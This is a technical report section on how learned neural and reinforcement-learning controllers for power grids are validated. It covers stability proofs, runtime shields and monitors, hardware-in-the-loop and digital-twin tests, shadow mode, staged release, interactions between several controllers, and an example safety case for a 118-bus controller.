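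A Lyapunov function lets engineers prove stability without simulating the grid step by step. It is a quantity *V* that is zero in the desired state and positive everywhere else. If *V* falls at every step, any deviation dies away. Suppose a frequency deviation *x* would grow by 5% a step on its own, and the controller subtracts *u*, so the next deviation is 1.05*x* − *u*. If engineers have proved that *u* always lies between 0.2*x* and 1.2*x*, the next deviation lies between −0.15*x* and 0.85*x*, and *V* = *x*² falls by at least 27.75% at each step.

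If the commands arrive one step late, this proof no longer holds. With *u* equal to 1.2 times the previous deviation, the frequency oscillates, and the swings grow by about 10% a step. The delay margin therefore still has to be tested separately.

In *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids*, Kamal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a Lyapunov condition into the training of a network that controls wind turbines in a small diesel and wind grid. The Lyapunov function is *V* = *x*ᵀ*Px*, where *x* holds four quantities, including the generator's speed, and training searches for the matrix *P* along with the network's weights. The condition includes neither delay nor disturbance. Meeting it shows that deviations die away, but doesn't limit how far the frequency falls before they do. The frequency limit appears only in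 the optimisation that produced the training examples, and the team used simulation to check that the network keeps the frequency within it.

### A verified controller for cyber-physical attacks

Maiti and Dey (2024), in *Smart Grid Security*, trained a controller that responds to attacks by shedding load or tripping generators sooner and in smaller amounts than conventional protection. The attacks included switching many household appliances at once, falsifying readings and opening breakers. In simulations of grids with 14, 37 and 39 buses, the controller kept the frequency between 59.5 and 60.5 Hz, while conventional protection let it drift far enough to damage customers' equipment.

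To verify the network, Maiti and Dey passed a whole set of possible observations through it, layer by layer, and split the set wherever a neuron could be either on or off. The program found counterexamples for the band from 59.5 to 60.5 Hz. It found none after they widened the band to between 58 and 62 Hz, outside which equipment may be damaged. The wider band is a legitimate but weaker claim, and a team that changes its claim after a failure should report both results, as Maiti and Dey did.

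The proof's scope is also unclear. The network's outputs are commands to breakers and generators, but the published algorithm compares them with a set of unsafe frequencies without modelling how the grid's frequency responds to a command. The evidence that the controller protects the grid therefore comes mainly from the simulations, which used one attack at a time.

### What the proofs assume

| | Giraud and colleagues | Albustami and colleagues | Kamal and colleagues |
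|---|---|---|---|
| Largest grid | 793 buses | 39 buses | 33-node microgrid, reduced to four quantities |
| What the proof covers | Size of limit violations in a single snapshot | Frequency for 2.5 seconds after a small rise in demand | Deviations die away |
| Topology | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Communication delay | Not applicable | None | None |
| Measurements | Exact demand at every bus | Exact state of the grid, and how fast demand is changing | Exact |

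None of these proofs would cover the 118-bus controller, because it changes the grid's topology. Engineers could repeat a proof for each topology, but the operating domain includes 1,072,632 combinations of missing lines. Giraud and colleagues allowed 100 seconds for each bound on their 118-bus grid. If each bound took that long, calculating one for every combination would take 3.4 years, not counting different substation arrangements.

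Stability proofs have the same problem. Han, Xu and Zhang (2025) point out in *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis* that a Lyapunov function learned by a neural network becomes invalid after any change in topology. They build theirs from small neural networks, each shared by all buses or lines of the same type, so it can be applied to a new topology without retraining. They validate it on a large sample of cases with unseen topologies, which does not prove that it is valid for every new topology.

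### Checking each action before it runs

A shield simulates each action the controller proposes by applying it to the latest state estimate in a power-flow program, then compares the result with the limits. If the action would break a limit, the shield replaces it, often with no action at all.

Blocking an action can also do harm. Suppose line B is rated at 350 MW but carries 400 MW, and the controller proposes a redispatch that would lower the flow to 360 MW by the next step. A strict shield blocks the redispatch because the flow would still exceed the rating, which leaves B at 400 MW. A better rule also compares the action's result with the result of doing nothing.

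Projection replaces an unsafe action with the closest safe one. *Contingency-constrained economic dispatch with safe reinforcement learning* (2022) uses it in a formally validated controller that schedules power in a microgrid, a small local grid that can run on its own. The microgrid must be able to cope with losing its link to the main grid. The method works backwards to find the states from which the microgrid could do so, and a safety layer projects any unsafe action onto the safe set. The paper demonstrates the method on a residential case with real measurements.

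Suppose the homes use 100 kW and the battery alone must be able to supply them for two hours. It must always hold at least 200 kWh. If it holds 250 kWh and the controller proposes selling 80 kW for an hour, projection cuts the sale to 50 kW. The guarantee holds only for outages of up to two hours, since a three-hour outage would need 300 kWh. Projection works better for battery output than for switching, because two topologies that differ by one breaker can have very different power flows.

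A monitor decides whether the controller should act. For the 118-bus controller, it checks whether the grid is within the operating domain, which includes limits on the age of the data and the number of missing lines. Other monitors compare measurements with a prediction. Maiti and Dey's anomaly detector tracks 19 quantities in each generator and raises an alarm when the differences between measured and predicted values over a short period exceed a threshold. If the threshold is too low, false alarms make the controller unusable. With 288 checks a day, a false alarm rate of 0.1% would stop the controller about every three and a half days.

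When the monitor stops the controller, a fallback takes over, such as the existing rules, a conventional optimiser or the operators. The fallback has to work with the grid as the controller left it. For example, a standing instruction written for the standard substation arrangement may be wrong if the controller has split three substations.

### A shield tested in Grid2Op

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, published in April 2026, compared controllers with and without a shield on Grid2Op's 14-bus grid and a larger grid. In the hierarchical controller, a policy sets topology goals and a lower layer carries them out. According to the paper's appendix, the only actions were to do nothing or to open one line. Each episode lasted at most 200 steps, or 16 hours and 40 minutes.

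| Test | Controller | Average steps survived | Average peak line loading | Actions blocked per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 buses, normal conditions | Ordinary policy | 164.3 | 92% | – |
| | Ordinary policy with shield | 187.6 | 89% | – |
| 14 buses, forced line outage | Ordinary policy | 50.4 | 121% | 0 |
| | Ordinary policy with shield | 158.0 | 114% | 23.6 |
| | Hierarchical with shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |
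| Larger grid | Ordinary policy | 200 | 88% | 0 |
| | Shield without hierarchy | 200 | 91% | 18.8 |
| | Hierarchical without shield | 200 | 98% | 0 |
| | Hierarchical with shield | 200 | 87% | 12.4 |

After a forced outage, the shield tripled the ordinary policy's survival, which is the study's best evidence that a shield helps a weak controller. The shield blocks actions that it predicts will overload a line, but average peak loading still reached 114%. This is probably because some outages leave an overload even if the controller does nothing, so the shield has no safe action to choose. The paper calls safety a "runtime invariant", which is too strong because the grid exceeded the loading limit in the paper's own tests.

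The hierarchical controller survived every step of the outage test. The shield blocked only one of its actions in every four episodes, so most of that success probably came from the policy. However, the test didn't include the hierarchical controller without a shield, so the policy's effect can't be separated from the shield's. On the larger grid every version survived, and the shield's only visible benefit was to lower the hierarchical controller's peak loading from 98% to 87%.

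The paper's description of the shield is also too inconsistent for another team to rebuild it. It gives the larger grid 118 buses but only 59 lines, when connecting 118 buses takes at least 117. It gives two loading limits, 100% and 98%, and two responses to a blocked action, substituting the closest safe action and doing nothing.

The shield simulates only one step ahead and doesn't check the N-1 rule, which is a more serious gap for an operator. It would therefore allow line C in the three-line grid to be opened at 500 MW, even though losing A or B would then overload the remaining line.

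### When controller and safeguard share bad data

All these safeguards depend on an accurate estimate of the grid's state. Suppose the meters on lines A and B share the scaling error described earlier, so the state estimate shows a transfer of 525 MW when the true figure is 600 MW. The controller takes no action, a shield that simulates from the same estimate does not override it, and the monitor, which also uses that estimate, raises no alarm.

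Stale topology has the same effect, because the shield's simulation and the controller both rely on a line that is no longer in service. Maiti and Dey's controller has a similar weakness, because it uses the line-flow readings that their simulated attackers falsify. It kept the frequency safe on the 14-bus grid with 40% of those readings falsified, but the attacks were not designed to mislead it.

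A shield can let through many more harmful actions if it reads the same data as the controller. Suppose one in 1,000 proposals is harmful and the shield misses 1% of harmful proposals. If the shield's misses are unrelated to the controller's errors, one proposal in 100,000 is harmful and reaches the grid. Now suppose that bad data cause 10% of the harmful proposals, and that the shield reads the same data and misses all of that 10%, while still missing 1% of the rest. About one proposal in 9,200 is then harmful and reaches the grid, which exceeds the running example's limit of one in 10,000 for automatic action.

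An independent shield needs some data from another source, such as breaker alarms, phasor measurements or a neighbouring operator's readings. A second copy of the software doesn't help if it reads the same database. Human approval has the same weakness when the operator's screen shows the same estimate.

### Testing the safeguard

Testers should examine the safeguard both on its own and with the controller. A good controller may rarely propose anything dangerous, so testing only the combination would hardly test the safeguard.

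| What to measure | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Missed dangerous actions | Send the shield actions that a more detailed model has found harmful, bypassing the controller |
| Needless blocking | Send actions that the detailed model has found safe, or better than doing nothing |
| Time to decide | Use the most congested grid states, with the computer under full load |
| Handover to the fallback | Stop the controller at every point in its cycle, including halfway through a redispatch |
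| Independence of data | Corrupt each shared input in turn, and count how often the controller and the shield fail together |

If the shield catches all of 3,000 harmful actions, testers can conclude with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one in 1,000 actions of that kind. The test set must include actions that cause voltage problems, growing swings or a failed N-1 check. If it contains only actions that cause simple overloads, a shield that checks for nothing else will catch them all.

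A shield may not have time to check every proposal fully. At the speed of RTE's program, checking the N-1 rule on the 118-bus grid would take about 56 seconds per proposal, longer than the 30 seconds the controller has for its whole run. Four processors would reduce this to 14 seconds. For faster control, Albustami and colleagues gave their filter only 20 milliseconds per step. It averaged 15.4 milliseconds in the hardest case but once took 86.9. Testers should therefore check what happens to a command when the shield hasn't finished in time.

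The handover test should also cover the return to normal. If the age of the data hovers around the 90-second limit, control could pass back and forth every few minutes, with each side undoing the other's redispatch. Requiring, say, 15 minutes of good data before the controller resumes would prevent this.

### Whether a shield solves the problem or moves it

Supporters of shields argue that a sound shield makes the learned part's errors tolerable. The April 2026 study describes its safety as "independent of policy quality or training distribution". A shield consists of written rules and a power-flow program, which engineers understand much better than a neural network. Engineers also don't have to prove anything about the network's behaviour over millions of topologies. The AI4RealNet controller supports this view. It completed most of its scenarios despite outdated sensitivity factors, probably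 because of its simulation check.

Critics reply that the shield only moves the validation problem, because someone still has to show that its grid model and data are accurate, that it checks the correct limits and that the fallback is safe. The quality of the learned controller also still matters. If retraining makes harmful proposals five times as frequent, a shield with the same miss rate lets five times as many through. A shield also can't make up for a controller that does too little, because it may not find a good action itself.

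The critics are right that a shield moves the problem, but it also makes some hazards easier to test for. If an overload appears immediately and the data are accurate, engineers can test the shield's response thoroughly without knowing anything about the neural network behind it. Most of those tests remain valid after the network is retrained, whereas the closed-loop tests must be repeated. A steady-state shield that reads the controller's own inputs adds little protection against voltage collapse, instability or false data, so for these hazards the controller needs as much testing as it would without a shield.

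## Hardware tests, shadow operation and staged release

A controller backed by a shield can pass every simulated test without ever having sent a message to a real substation. Operators can then test it in stages, each closer to live control, so that new kinds of mistakes first appear where they do little damage. The table shows example stages for the 118-bus controller, with invented conditions.

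| Stage | What it adds | What it still can't show | Move on when | Go back when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed dynamic simulator | Power swings, voltage collapse, protection | Faults in real computers, links and relays | The controller meets every pass mark | An action causes a new breach |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | Real computing times, message formats, relay logic | Errors in the grid model | Results match the simulator's, and every handover works | A difference from the simulator has no explanation |
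| Replay in a digital twin | The operator's own grid and its past disturbances | Disturbances unlike any on record | The twin reproduces past events, and the controller meets the marks in them | The twin fails to reproduce a new event |
| Shadow mode | Live data, with all their gaps and oddities | The effect of the controller's actions | 300 days pass, covering every season, with no unexplained stop | Live data contain a fault that earlier tests left out |
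| Advice | Operators' judgement, and the effect of approved actions | The effect of rejected actions | Operators reject 90% of harmful proposals, and flows change as predicted | A harmful proposal gets approved |
| Limited automatic action | Sequences of the controller's own actions | Large actions and rare events | A year passes without harm, and flows still change as predicted | Any action does harm |
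| Wider automatic action | Effects across the whole grid | Events too rare to have occurred yet | – | Any action does harm, or the grid or software changes |

Before release, the team should set the conditions for returning the controller to an advice-only role, because a failure is easiest to explain away once a control room depends on the tool. A controller whose rate of harmful actions is exactly at the limit for automatic operation, one in 10,000, has a 31% chance of at least one harmful action in its first year. One harmful action therefore doesn't prove that the controller exceeds the limit, but the controller should return to giving only advice until someone has found the cause.

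Stopping altogether must also be an acceptable result. Idaho National Laboratory's *Cognito Workbook 2026* (2026) begins with a critical assessment of opportunities and consequences, and organisations can stop there, before planning any implementation.

### Connecting real equipment to a simulated grid

A hardware-in-the-loop test replaces part of the simulation with real equipment. A real-time simulator calculates the grid's voltages and currents in steps of perhaps 50 microseconds, and it must finish each step before the next is due. Converters turn the results into the signals that substation equipment would receive. The equipment responds, and the simulator includes its response in the next step.

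Suppose the 118-bus controller wants to open a busbar coupler. In a software simulator, the breaker opens on command, but a real remote terminal unit must first select the breaker, and it cancels the selection if the command to open doesn't follow within, say, 10 seconds. If the shield runs its 14-second N-1 check between the two messages, every switching command fails. The decision rule is sound, and simulation would expose the fault only if someone had modelled the timeout.

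The term "hardware test" covers very different tests, so a reviewer should ask which part was hardware and whether the controller's output reached it. Maiti and Dey used an OPAL-RT real-time simulator to emulate their 14-, 37- and 39-bus grids during attacks. Their results are useful evidence about real-time behaviour, but much weaker evidence about relays and substation links.

*SafePowerGraph-HIL* (Ma and Ghamizi, 2025) simulated a 9-bus grid in real time and sent its data through SCADA to a cloud database, where a graph neural network estimated the grid's state. This tests the data path, which many studies skip. But the network issues no commands, so the test can't show how a grid responds to a controller.

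Other hardware work concerns single devices. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Inverter Control* (2024) tunes inverter settings, and EPRI supported the hardware validation. *An Improved Deep Reinforcement Learning Control Strategy for Traction Dual Rectifiers* (2026) connects a simulated train rectifier to a separate real-time controller. Two of the difficulties it lists also apply to grid controllers: the neural network must produce its output fast enough not to add delay, and real hardware may sample less often than a simulator.

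A small physical grid goes one step further, because the cables and inverters are real too. *Tuning and Testing an Online Feedback Optimization Controller* (2024) describes tests on a 400-volt laboratory grid at RWTH Aachen University, with 850 metres of cable and a connection to the public network. Every five seconds the controller set the output of a battery and one solar inverter. The team didn't have to invent disturbances, because the voltage at the public connection fluctuated, a car charger drew varying power and other inverters operated outside the controller's control. The controller follows a feedback rule rather than a learned one, but a learned controller could be tested the same way. Such a test would not show how a controller handles transmission switching.

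### Replaying disturbances in a digital twin

A digital twin is a model of a particular grid that the grid's operator keeps up to date with measurements from it. Testers first check whether the twin reproduces a recorded disturbance. If it does, they rerun the disturbance with the controller in place of the human operators.

The comparison also shows how far to trust the twin. In the running example, testers treat loadings of 90–100% as unresolved to allow for simulation error. If the twin stays within 4% of the measurements across 60 past disturbances, the team can argue for narrowing that band to 96–100%. This argument holds only for topologies like those in the 60 disturbances. If the controller splits substations in new ways, nobody has checked the twin's accuracy for the resulting topologies.

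Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) came close to this stage in *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems*. They ran all their tests in simulation, but used the production model of ISO New England, the region's grid operator. The model has about 21,000 buses and 19,000 breakers, and they reduced it to about 1,200 buses by merging buses joined only by breakers.

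A voltage controller was trained on 20 selected outages of one or two elements, then tested on ten new ones in 5,000 scenarios. It corrected the voltages in a single step every time. This is encouraging, but the scenarios contain only ten different outages, so they are far from 5,000 independent tests of new topologies. In the earlier test with the 20 outages, the top score marks cases in which the outage itself had already removed the voltage problem. Repeating the tests without any control action would show how many of the successes needed the controller.

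Shi and colleagues also trained voltage controllers on 14-bus and 200-bus grids with wrong line impedances, including random errors of up to 20% on every line, and tested them on grids with the correct impedances. The errors barely affected voltage control. Wrong line data did much more harm in the low-voltage study by Hoppe and colleagues. The two results are compatible because the grids, measurements and tasks all differ, but a team can't assume that either result will hold on its own grid.

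A test that uses real operating data isn't necessarily a replay. *Coordinated Frequency Control through Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) used 120,000 snapshots of the East China Grid, but relied on a model for the grid's response to each action. Its agents chose an action in under 20 milliseconds.

### Why shadow mode never tests the controller's own actions

In shadow mode, which control engineers also call open-loop testing, the controller runs on live data but only logs its proposals, while operators run the grid as usual. This is the first chance to see how the controller handles events such as a meter replacement, a database restart or a holiday with unusual demand.

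What it can't test follows from the way the grid moves from one moment to the next. Let *s*ₜ be the state of the grid, *w*ₜ the weather, demand and accidents, and *f* the grid's response. In shadow mode,

*s*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*s*ₜ, operators' action, *w*ₜ).

The formula does not include the controller's action. Every five minutes, the operators' decisions determine the next state regardless of what the controller proposed, so the effects of its mistakes and successes can't accumulate.

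Suppose the three-line grid carries 600 MW and the controller proposes cutting the transfer by 75 MW. The operators expect demand to fall soon and do nothing. The transfer is still 600 MW at the next run, so the controller repeats the proposal, and after an hour the log contains 12 identical proposals. If the proposals had been carried out, the power plants would have started changing their output after the first one. We can't tell from the log whether the controller would then have stopped, or ordered another 75 MW cut because the plants were still adjusting.

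A controller with a memory causes a further problem. It may record that it ordered 75 MW, detect no response and classify the plant as failed. Testers therefore have to give it an input indicating that nobody carried out the order, so the version in shadow mode differs slightly from the one they will release.

Simulating each proposal from the live grid state shows part of what would have happened if it had been carried out, and the same method works for proposals that operators reject. At ten proposals a day, 300 days yield 3,000 proposals, just enough to support an upper limit of one harmful proposal in 1,000 if none causes harm in the simulation. But 12 copies of the same proposal count as one case, so the number of distinct cases may be much smaller than 3,000.

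### What control rooms have tried

A learned controller can be installed in a control room for years without acting on the grid. *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation*, a 2020 paper by the prototype's developers, describes a prototype in the control centre of Jiangsu Electric Power Company, part of China's State Grid. It exchanged data with the energy management system every five minutes and calculated voltage settings in under 20 milliseconds. The developers retrained it periodically. They cite numerical studies on actual grid snapshots, which support at most a claim about shadow operation.

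The prototype followed early work such as Grid Mind. *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Diao, Wang and colleagues, 2019) tested Grid Mind in tens of thousands of scenarios on a 14-bus grid. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Electric Transmission Voltage Control* (Thayer and Overbye, 2020) described experiments on grids of up to 500 buses and was more reserved. It considered such methods promising but in need of more research before they could consistently beat conventional ones.

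The AI now reaching control rooms mostly reads and sorts information and makes suggestions. Stewart and colleagues described the Californian operator CAISO as piloting an outage assistant in 2025, and CAISO has since put one into production. Khuhro reports in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that the assistant analyses more than 500 next-day outage requests in under eight minutes each night, and that human reviewers make the decisions. Reviewing a day's requests takes around 40 hours of analysts' time.

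Khuhro works for OATI, which built the tool with CAISO. He reports figures on speed but no rate for dangerous outages that the tool fails to flag. When asked about such misses, the panel he describes recommended comparing the results with classical methods, checking each area separately and keeping humans in the loop. Human review is weak protection if reviewers come to rely on the tool. CAISO could test for such reliance by adding requests with known conflicts to the nightly batch.

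The European project AI4REALNET, which produced the benchmark discussed earlier, is building an assistant that suggests actions to operators and tries to predict when its own agents will fail. Bessa's *AINETUS* lists RTE and TenneT among the partners and gives April 2026 as the planned date for combining the components on a machine at RTE. Even a working installation would still be some way from a trial with operators on shift.

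In May 2026, PNNL launched a programme called EVE@PNNL to bring AI tools to operators in a simulated control room, "without real-world consequences" (PNNL, 2026). The programme is based at the laboratory's operations centre, which has two configurable control rooms, uses real and synthetic grid data, and hosts experienced operators for training (PNNL, *The Electricity Infrastructure Operations Center Marks 20 Years of Advancing Grid Innovation*, 2026). In July, the laboratory partnered with Amazon Web Services to develop and evaluate AI systems there (PNNL, 2026). The planned uses include deciding where to cut power during wildfires and how to keep it flowing in a hurricane, according to AZoM.

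The announcements contain aims but no test results. Still, a centre like this could provide evidence that is hard to get elsewhere. Its trainees could take part in the sessions that measure how many harmful proposals operators reject. With two control rooms, it could also test what happens when one operator has an AI adviser and a neighbouring operator doesn't.

None of these accounts describes automatic switching on a live grid, and PJM rules it out for now. Khan (2026) writes in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, "We're not talking about autonomous operation of the grid".

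### Acting on live equipment

Swissgrid's balancing software remains the clearest case of AI acting on a national grid, although Swissgrid's own account does not make clear whether the software's decision rule is learned.

T&D World's *UK Trial Demonstrates Data Centers Can Adjust Electricity Demand Using AI Technology* (2026) describes several days of tests in London, in which National Grid and its partners let AI software control the power demand of 96 graphics processors in a data centre. In more than 200 simulated grid events, the software cut demand by up to 40% without interrupting key computing tasks. In one scenario, it cut about 30% within 30 seconds. These figures come from the trial partners themselves. The trial shows that real equipment can reduce its load when instructed, but because the grid events were simulated, it does not show how a thousand such sites responding together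 would affect frequency and voltage.

A cautious first stage for the 118-bus controller would allow automatic redispatch of up to 20 MW at three power plants on weekdays, with an operator able to cancel it. Redispatch would be automated before switching because it works gradually and operators can reverse it.

Live experience at this stage can't show that the controller meets its pass mark. If one action a day falls within the limits, a year without harm gives an upper bound of 3/365, or about one harmful action in 120, far above the pass mark of one in 10,000. Most of the evidence about rare harm still has to come from simulation, and the live actions serve mainly to check the simulator. After each action, testers compare the predicted and measured changes in every important flow. A controller that has done no harm but whose predictions are often wrong isn't ready for larger actions.

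### When several controllers share a grid

All of these stages test one controller while everyone else behaves as before. *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, a RAND working paper by Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), examines what happens as more participants in a grid adopt AI. It adapts a game-theory model in which generators choose how much power to produce, and load aggregators, who buy on behalf of consumers, choose how much to take. One randomly chosen participant at a time can change its plan. A single score measures everyone's combined welfare, with a heavy penalty when production and consumption don't match.

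AI could give a participant one of four advantages: a wider range of options, more frequent decisions, fewer lost connections or a stronger tendency to pick the best option. Tapia and colleagues tested each advantage separately, with 1, 3, 6, 10 or 12 AI users on each side of the market, and also with AI on only one side. They ran each setting 50 times, with 1,000 decisions per run.

Only the wider range of options caused problems. AI users could consider every plan, while participants without AI could consider only plans close to their current one. With one or three AI users on each side, the score settled at roughly −15,000, close to its maximum of about zero. With more AI users, the score rose faster at first, but more and more runs then fell towards a poor and very stable state at about −4.5 million. When everyone had to stay close to their current plan, the runs did not collapse, but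 the score settled at about −970,000, well short of the best result.

This happens because participants choose plans at random, with better plans more likely, so they occasionally pick a bad one. If each participant can make only small changes, the next can correct the mistake, but with every option open, one participant can make a mistake too large for the others to repair.

A rough calculation shows why tests of a single controller would miss this. Suppose a participant with every option open makes an irreparable choice in one of every 1,000 turns it takes. The chance that a run of 1,000 turns contains such a choice is 10% if a tenth of the participants are like this, 39% if half are, and 63% if all are, even though the individual controller is equally good in all three cases.

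These results are weak evidence for predicting how real grids will behave. The model represents "AI" as a longer menu of options, not a trained system, and the same collapse occurred when Tapia and colleagues gave everyone the full menu, as the original model does. They couldn't fully reproduce the original model's published results. The model omits line overloads and cascades, and the working paper has not been formally peer reviewed. RAND's public summary describes thousands of simulations of "a working power grid", which makes the study sound closer to practice than it is.

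The warning about testing is better supported than the numbers. Suppose two control rooms each run a copy of a controller that would pass a test on its own, and both can redispatch plants that feed the three-line grid. The transfer is 600 MW, and each controller orders a 75 MW reduction to bring it to 525 MW. Together they reduce it to 450 MW. Each then detects 75 MW of unused capacity and cancels its order, so the transfer returns to 600 MW.

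Testers should repeat the closed-loop tests with copies of the controller in neighbouring areas, then with a different product, and then with the neighbours' existing rules, increasing the number of controllers until something goes wrong. They should also stop all the copies at once, since a shared data fault could do that. Capping the size of each action is an easy remedy to try, and Tapia and colleagues suggest doing so by limiting the range of options. An operator has to know who else uses AI in order to test with the right neighbours. This is a good reason to adopt RAND's proposal that power companies report any use of AI. RAND also wants regulators to provide sandboxes where companies can try AI before it reaches the grid.

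### Changes after release

Test results apply only to the versions of the controller and grid that were tested, and both will change. The next table lists the tests that the team for the 118-bus controller would repeat after a change.

| Change | Tests to repeat | Earliest stage to return to |
|---|---|---|
| New line or rebuilt substation | Topology, contingencies, wrong breaker positions | Dynamic simulator |
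| Retraining | All closed-loop tests, and a new search for attacks | Dynamic simulator |
| Large new load, such as a data centre | Voltage, stability, sudden loss of the load | Dynamic simulator |
| Software or server update, same decision rule | Computing time, lost messages, handover, and identical answers to stored inputs | Hardware-in-the-loop |
| New meters or estimator settings | Sensor faults, missing and falsified data | Digital twin |
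| AI controller in a neighbouring area | Joint tests of both controllers | Digital twin |

Routine updates belong in the table because both losses of automatic generation control in NERC's review followed such updates. If an update leaves the decision rule unchanged, the controller should give exactly the same answers as before on a few thousand stored inputs. Any difference means that the update changed more than its supplier described.

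Retraining requires the most testing, since it can change every decision the controller makes. The average score may improve even as new failures appear. Suppose the old version failed 15 of 1,000 scenarios and the new one fails 12, but 9 of those 12 are scenarios the old version handled. Operators who had learned where the old version failed would not know about these nine. The report on a new version should list each new failure.

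This is also why continuous learning on a live grid is hard to defend. The fault matrix alone takes five days on one processor, and the other tests take longer. If a controller retrained itself every night, no version in service would ever have completed the tests. The panel that Khuhro described likewise advised against updating language-model tools "blindly in real time". The developers of the Jiangsu prototype retrained it periodically, which is workable if each new version stays in shadow mode until it has passed the tests.

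Some changes happen without notice, such as a meter drifting or a power plant starting to respond more slowly. A drift alarm can catch these by tracking the gap between predicted and measured flows. Suppose the gap after each action averages zero and has a standard deviation of 5 MW. The average over 25 actions should then have a standard deviation of only 1 MW, so the alarm can sound when that average passes 3 MW in either direction. At ten actions a day, it would check every two and a half days and give a false alarm about once in two and a half years. It won't detect changes that matter only in a disturbance, such as new protection settings at a solar plant, so engineers still have to report those.

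Investigators need to be able to replay an event when something goes wrong, so the log has to record the controller's inputs with their timestamps, its exact version, its proposal, the shield's decision, what the operator did and how the power flows changed. Reports should cover harmful proposals that somebody stopped as well as those that reached the grid. A controller that just meets the advisory pass mark makes three or four harmful proposals a year, and each one becomes a new test scenario.

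### A one-page safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The example below is for the 118-bus controller and uses invented results.

Claim: version 3.2 of the controller can safely advise operators on switching and redispatch for the next 12 months, within its operating domain.

| Part of the claim | Evidence | Gaps |
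|---|---|---|
| It relieves overloads | Cleared 191 of 200 relievable overloads (95.5%) | With 200 cases, the true rate could be as low as 92% |
| It rarely proposes harm | 2 harmful proposals in 6,500 independent simulated cases, so below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence | No test with the AI controller that a neighbour plans to install |
| Operators catch harmful proposals | Rejected 59 of 60 in a control-room simulator | They knew they were being watched; no sessions yet with falsified screens |
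| It keeps voltage and swings within limits | No new breach in 900 dynamic simulations | Protection settings unconfirmed at 12 of 40 solar plants |
| It stops when data are bad | Stopped in 2,985 of 3,000 cases (99.5%) | A scaling error shared by several meters breaks no data limit, so it doesn't stop |
| It answers in time | 99.7% of 86,400 runs in shadow mode took under 30 seconds | Only 40 hours of shadow mode had heavy congestion |
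| It resists manipulated data | Overloads in 33 of 500 attack scenarios, against 35 under existing rules; no avoidable blackout | A better search might find worse attacks |
| It causes no avoidable blackout | None in the 1,440 runs of the fault matrix | The matrix gives no failure rate |

The controller should stay in shadow mode for now. It should start advising operators once engineers have confirmed the 12 plants' settings and repeated the dynamic simulations, and once operators reject at least 90% of harmful proposals in sessions where their screens show falsified data. It should not be allowed to act automatically. The case should be reviewed after any change to the grid or the software, and before the neighbour's controller starts.

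If a manager wanted to begin with advice on redispatch alone, since the doubts about swings mostly concern switching, the team would first have to repeat the overload test with switching disabled. The controller used both redispatch and switching to clear those 191 overloads, and it might clear far fewer with redispatch alone.

A reviewer can often recognise a weak safety case without rerunning anything:

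- The claim names no version, operating domain or end date, or the tests used an older version than the one up for release.
- Results appear as averages or percentages without the number of cases, and nobody explains what happened to runs without a solution.
- "Real-world" turns out to mean recorded data, or "hardware-in-the-loop" a simulator with no real equipment attached.
- Agreement with operators in shadow mode serves as proof that the controller's actions work.
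- The shield, the monitor and the operator's screen count as three safeguards although they share one state estimate.
- The list of gaps is empty, or the decision would be the same if every gap turned out badly.
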